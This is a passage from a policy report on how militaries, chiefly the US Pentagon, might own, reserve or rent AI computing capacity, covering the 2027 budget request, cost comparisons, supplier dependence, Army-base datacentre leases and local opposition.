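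Rehman and colleagues also worry that states might attack too early because of bad intelligence, and call the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this phrase describes the pursuit of total dominance better than the attempt to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some promise in deterrence but expect it to slow AI, not stop it permanently. They warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

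The German record suggests that one successful attack could lead the victim to disperse its equipment and hide it better, as the ball-bearing industry did. The victim would also still have any copies of its models and research kept elsewhere. To hold a determined state back for long, a saboteur might have to attack repeatedly, as the Allies did at Leuna, and each attack on a nuclear-armed country would risk a wider war. The datacentre strikes of 2026 do not test the proposal, because no attacker is known to have aimed at stopping superintelligence.

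Two of the RAND critics have since suggested alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends making AI systems and their supporting industries more resilient, so that an attacker has less to gain. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which works only while datacentres stay vulnerable. If a government hardens its datacentres against ordinary wartime strikes, a rival may take the work as preparation for a bid for dominance.

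## Whether militaries should own, reserve or rent computing capacity

A military that wants dependable computing capacity can own datacentres, pay companies to keep capacity ready for an emergency, or rent what it uses from day to day. Each arrangement has a different weakness, so most large forces will probably use a mixture.

| | Own | Reserve | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of access | Years to build, then immediate | Hours or days after activation | Minutes, if capacity is free |
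| Secrecy | Best for classified work | Poor, unless companies prepare secure machines in advance | Good only on machines approved for secret work |
| Cost | High even when the machines are idle | A standing fee, plus the price of use | Low for occasional work, high for constant work |
| Outdated chips | The government's problem | Mostly the company's problem | The company's problem |
| Survival under attack | Stronger buildings, but probably fewer of them | More sites, with ordinary commercial protection | The same, if the contract lets work move |

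### The $46 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the Pentagon's current computing as disconnected clusters of GPUs, bought piecemeal, and calls this inefficient and financially unsustainable. It proposes replacing these clusters with a planned system that the government would mostly own.

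Under the plan, regional centres inside and outside the continental United States would support a "strategic training core" for AI models. They would also support operations from sites beside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each part of the world. Computers in shipping containers would go closer to the fighting. This resembles the layered design that Kaluderovic recommends. The name "sovereign" is slightly misleading, because some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

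James Mazol said in September that the Pentagon can't use commercial datacentres to train models on classified data. A government-owned training core would solve that problem, but renting more ordinary capacity would not.

Press reports give different figures for the programme. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" of hardened datacentres, approved for highly sensitive intelligence, and the first GPUs to put in them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covers a much smaller sum, and MeriTalk uses "sovereign AI arsenal" for the whole $46 billion. The Pentagon's line-by-line table accounts for all three figures.

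| Office that would spend the money | Type of spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Equipment | $29.5 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs Pentagon networks | Equipment | $4.2 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Total | | $46.0 billion |

The matching amounts imply that the AI Arsenal is the largest part of the $46.0 billion, not an addition to it. DefenseScoop also links the AI Arsenal to a new National Security Investment Fund. The two share a budget line, but the Pentagon lists the fund's $1.0 billion separately.

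The $29.5 billion request would buy far more computing than the Pentagon is known to have used. Half of it would buy about 430,000 chips at the H100's launch price, 36 times the roughly 12,000 that language-model use would have needed on its busiest reported day in the Iran war. But daily use reportedly grew about 45-fold during that campaign, and another increase of that size would need 540,000 chips. A Pentagon official also told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government, so it may be wrong to judge the request's size by military demand alone.

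### What Congress has done with it

All of the $46.0 billion was in a $350 billion package, separate from the regular defence budget request, that the administration wanted Congress to pass by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget legislation by simple majority. This made the programme unusually exposed, since by MeriTalk's figures it made up almost four-fifths of the $58.5 billion sought for AI and joint command systems.

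The package struggled to win Republican support. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the framework House Republicans unveiled in July had only $60 billion for defence. The House adopted the accompanying budget resolution by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections. After Democrats won control of Congress from January, President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion immediately.

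Few people seem to expect the $350 billion defence bill to pass. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) says some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought any smaller version would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Datacentres would then have to compete with replacement missiles for funding.

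Senate appropriators have saved part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their regular spending bill. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the bill includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts. It also includes $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, both of which the administration had requested as one-time money. If the munitions contracts also count towards the $69 billion, about $13 billion remains for everything else, including drones. Even if all of that went to AI infrastructure, it would cover less than a third of the amount requested for it.

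The committee's objection to one-time money applies to datacentres too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. MeriTalk reports that House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". One-time money can suit a building, which the government constructs once, but it suits recurring expenses such as electricity, staff and replacement chips much less well. More than a quarter of the $46.0 billion was for operation and maintenance.

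The annual defence authorisation bill can't fill the funding gap, because it sets policy and permits spending but doesn't supply the money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text dated 8 December, includes a pilot programme for automated tools that protect data in AI systems, a demonstration of a shared system for combat data, and a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor requirements. The datacentres would still need funding from an appropriation or a reconciliation bill, and by late November Congress had passed neither for them.

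### What ownership is good for

A military that owns its datacentre does not have to wait for other customers to free up capacity. It can also decide who enters the building, which networks connect to it and how heavily it is fortified. For a model trained on intelligence from human agents or intercepted messages, these advantages may justify almost any reasonable price.

But a military that buys chips still has them when better ones come out. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a four-year-old chip does a quarter as much work per dollar of purchase price as a new one. A company can move old chips to less demanding customers, while the Pentagon would have to find less demanding work or ask Congress for replacements. Old chips would still be adequate for retraining a small image detector but poorly suited to competing with frontier laboratories.

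The building will outlast several generations of chips, so a government could own a secure building with its power supply and lease the machines inside. The contractor-operated part of the Pentagon's request could allow something like this, though the budget documents give few details.

State-owned datacentres are vulnerable too. In 2025, a datacentre fire in South Korea destroyed a government storage system that held civil servants' work files and had no backup. Hardening helps protect a site against blast, but an owner with a few excellent sites still needs copies of its data elsewhere. The Pentagon's overseas centres would have shorter links to the forces they serve, but in some regions they would also be closer to enemy missiles.

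### A reserve on the model of the airlines

Proposals for a computing reserve borrow from the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the United States created in 1951. US airlines promise aircraft and crews for emergencies, and in return can compete for the government's peacetime transport business. Commanders can activate the fleet in three stages, for a minor regional crisis, a major regional war or national mobilisation. An airline normally has 24 to 48 hours to ready an aircraft after receiving a mission. The airline's crew still flies the plane, but the military decides where it goes.

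A computing version might work similarly. Companies would pledge a number of chips for each stage. On activation, they would save each model's progress and pause their least urgent work, such as experimental training runs. Military staff would then load software that they had already tested on the same type of machine. Pruet and colleagues use the term "Compute Mobilization Latency" for the delay between the order and the first useful output. A government could hold regular exercises to measure this delay and check that the pledged chips have the right software.

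The US president can already use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. This helps when a company with suitable machines would rather serve someone else, but not when no suitable machines exist, which is the main difficulty for classified work.

A military can't switch a commercial server to secret work as easily as it can use an airliner, which needs little modification to carry soldiers. The building must keep out unauthorised people and signals, the administrators need security clearances, and the machines need separate networks and government approval for their software. Clearing a new employee can take months, so most of this preparation has to happen before a war begins. When the military has finished with the machines, someone must make sure that no secrets remain on them. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted while they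 work on it, which reduces how far the military must trust the datacentre's staff. But security officials would still have to trust the chip, its maker and the surrounding software.

The airline fleet suggests a partial solution. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon activated 18 civilian aircraft. They carried evacuees onward from safer airports rather than flying into Kabul, which left more military aircraft free for the dangerous part of the journey. A computing reserve could similarly take over unclassified work, such as payroll, maintenance records and translating public broadcasts, and leave the secure machines to classified work. The gain is limited to the secure capacity that unclassified work now uses. If that is 30 per cent, moving the work frees 30 per cent, however many commercial chips are in reserve.

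#### A comparison of costs

Whether a reserve saves money depends mostly on how often the military needs it. Suppose a force normally uses 2,000 chips but needs 12,000 for 38 days of fighting each year. Owning a chip costs $15,000 a year, including its share of the building, power and staff. Renting one costs $3 an hour, or $26,280 for a full year, and companies charge a tenth of that rate to keep a chip on call.

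| Arrangement | Cost for the year |
|---|---|
| Own all 12,000 | $180 million |
| Own 2,000 and reserve 10,000 | $84 million |
| Rent everything | $80 million |
| Own 2,000 and rent the rest when needed | $57 million |

These prices are assumptions, but moderate changes to them would not alter the pattern. Owning a chip is cheaper than renting it only if the force uses it more than 57 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to own enough for constant work and get the rest elsewhere. The reserve costs $26 million more than renting at short notice, but the force can be fairly sure of getting the chips. Renting could fail badly in a national emergency, when banks, hospitals and other agencies might all want more computing in the same week.

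The reserve is affordable in this example only because companies can rent its chips to other customers for most of the year. If secrecy required companies to keep all 10,000 chips idle in secure buildings and charge full rent, the total would be about $290 million, which is more than the cost of owning everything. A commercial reserve is therefore a good way to handle a surge in unclassified work, but the government may have to own much of its spare capacity for classified work.

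### Renting from eight companies

The Pentagon already rents a great deal of computing capacity. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some supply cloud computing, some supply closed frontier models, and Reflection, a start-up, develops open-weight models.

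Even under these agreements, each commercial system needs official authority to operate and to connect to a military network before it can be used for secret work. Cameron Stanley named these approvals among the bureaucratic roadblocks his office was trying to remove. Once a system is approved, the military can rent new hardware for secret work. The supplier replaces outdated chips, and the military's engineers can concentrate on using the new ones.

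Having eight suppliers also gives the Pentagon some protection if one fails or withdraws. But it may still depend heavily on individual companies, because the same service may need both a cloud company and a model developer, and several of the eight rely on Nvidia's chips. The Pentagon's independence depends on whether it can replace each part of a system without rebuilding everything around it.

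#### Why owning chips does not secure a model

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could use Anthropic's models for. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. Its officials denied wanting to do either, but objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. They declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and moved its work to other suppliers.

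Both arguments have merit. Voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of use, and a commander needs to know before a battle which requests the software will reject. But a developer may know more than its customer about where a model fails, and requiring use to be lawful is a weak safeguard where the law does not yet address the technology.

Even if the Pentagon had owned every datacentre and chip that ran Claude, it would still have depended on Anthropic for permission to use the model, engineers to fix faults and new versions to keep up with rivals. A state that held a copy of the weights could physically keep running the model after a dispute with Anthropic, but the model would slowly fall behind newer ones and would retain any refusals Anthropic had trained into it.

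Open-weight models offer more independence, because the Pentagon could run one on its own hardware and fine-tune it without anyone's permission, though it would start some months behind the best closed models. The Pentagon could also train a frontier model itself. The 29-day training run in the earlier estimate would cost less than half a per cent of the $46.0 billion request, but the Pentagon would also have to pay for the many experiments that precede such a run and recruit the researchers. Keeping contracts with several developers is a much cheaper way to guard against losing one of them, and the Pentagon's replacement of Claude within months suggests that this can work.

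### Commercial datacentres on Army land

In November 2026 the US Army offered companies land on nine bases for power plants and datacentres. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years and could be extended, and that companies have until 18 January 2027 to apply. The sites range from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to Tooele Army Depot in Utah. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the offer as part of a programme to bring private investment into military infrastructure.

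The Army would lease the land to a company for commercial datacentres. Such a lease does not by itself entitle the Army to use any of the computing capacity. The Army would need a further agreement, which could reserve some of the capacity or require part of the building to meet the standards for secret work. These terms would be easiest to get before construction starts, when the company still wants the land.

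The more immediate benefit may be electricity. The Army prefers a power plant and a datacentre together, will consider a power plant alone, and will reject any proposal for only a datacentre. If the public grid fails, a site must have power again within an hour and keep it for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules will require most American bases to run independently for three months. The 14-day minimum would cover only part of that period, but a large private power plant on the base could be a useful start.

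Security rules could make military land less attractive to datacentre investors. In July the House passed a version of the defence bill that would have kept certain foreign-made circuit boards, chips and other components out of datacentres on Pentagon land. The Army warned that this could endanger more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The rule makes most sense for datacentres that will handle military data. The Army gains less from it when the tenants are ordinary commercial customers, although compromised equipment might still be used to spy on the rest of the base.

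### Support and protection without ownership

A government can also try to make private capacity larger or safer without running it. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can lend to companies that make things the armed forces need, buy from them or commit to future purchases. The president normally has to determine first that an item is essential to national defence and that American industry would not provide it in time without help. President Trump issued determinations under the Act in April 2026, but a determination only permits spending and does not fund it. That month the Pentagon requested nearly $30 billion for purchases under the Act, with microelectronics and critical minerals among the intended uses. The request was in the same stalled package as the AI datacentres.

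In September 2024 Britain designated datacentres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. This gave operators closer contact with the security agencies and a government team to watch for threats and coordinate the response to an emergency. The designation does not give ministers the right to use the machines, and it does not provide air defence or planning permission for new sites. It is mainly useful for preparing for accidents, cyberattacks and sabotage, about which the state may have information that operators lack.

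Japan has relied more on subsidies. It named cloud software as a critical product under its economic security law in 2022, and in April 2024 it promised up to ¥72.5 billion, then about $470 million, to help five domestic companies build AI computing capacity. Most of the money went to Sakura Internet. The subsidy reduces Japan's dependence on foreign clouds but not on foreign chips, because the companies were buying Nvidia's.

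Companies in the United States already build datacentres on a huge scale, so public money would probably achieve more by protecting datacentres than by building them. A government could make its support conditional on companies keeping backups in another region, holding spare transformers and regularly testing that they can move work between sites. Those conditions would also make it more credible that capacity reserved for the military would be available when needed.

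### Power, water and land

People who live near proposed datacentres often see the drawbacks much more clearly than the military benefit. Cook cites an August 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania in which roughly three in five American adults opposed new datacentres in their area. Opposition had risen sharply in about four months and was highest among people under 30. Shortly before the Army's announcement, the group Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause in building datacentres on public land.

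Water use shows why national figures do not settle local disputes. American datacentres use an estimated 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, which could rise to as much as 110 billion by 2030. Public water systems supply close to 40 billion gallons a day, so datacentres currently use about half a day's supply each year. But the national share matters little to a dry town whose wells serve a new datacentre. The Army has partly accepted this point, as it wants proposals to avoid aquifers and use sources such as recycled industrial water. That requirement matters most at places like Tooele, in one of the driest states.

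A datacentre with its own power plant puts less strain on the local grid, but its neighbours may get a gas plant's noise and fumes instead of higher electricity bills. In the pollution lawsuit against xAI, government lawyers cited Grok's military value as a reason to dismiss the case. If courts widely accepted that argument, people living beside a datacentre could lose an ordinary legal protection because the Pentagon was one of its customers.

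In June the House Armed Services Committee rejected amendments on datacentres (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). But three weeks later House appropriators added language to their spending bill that requires scrutiny of proposed datacentres on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

The United States may need datacentres to keep up with China, as supporters of construction say, but that is weak evidence that it needs any particular one. The Pentagon's known use of language models requires only a tiny share of the country's AI chips, so most commercial datacentres could be built elsewhere, or use less water, without affecting the armed forces. If the Army wants residents to accept a datacentre for military reasons, it could publish how much of the site's computing capacity its forces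 would have the right to use and how quickly they could get it.
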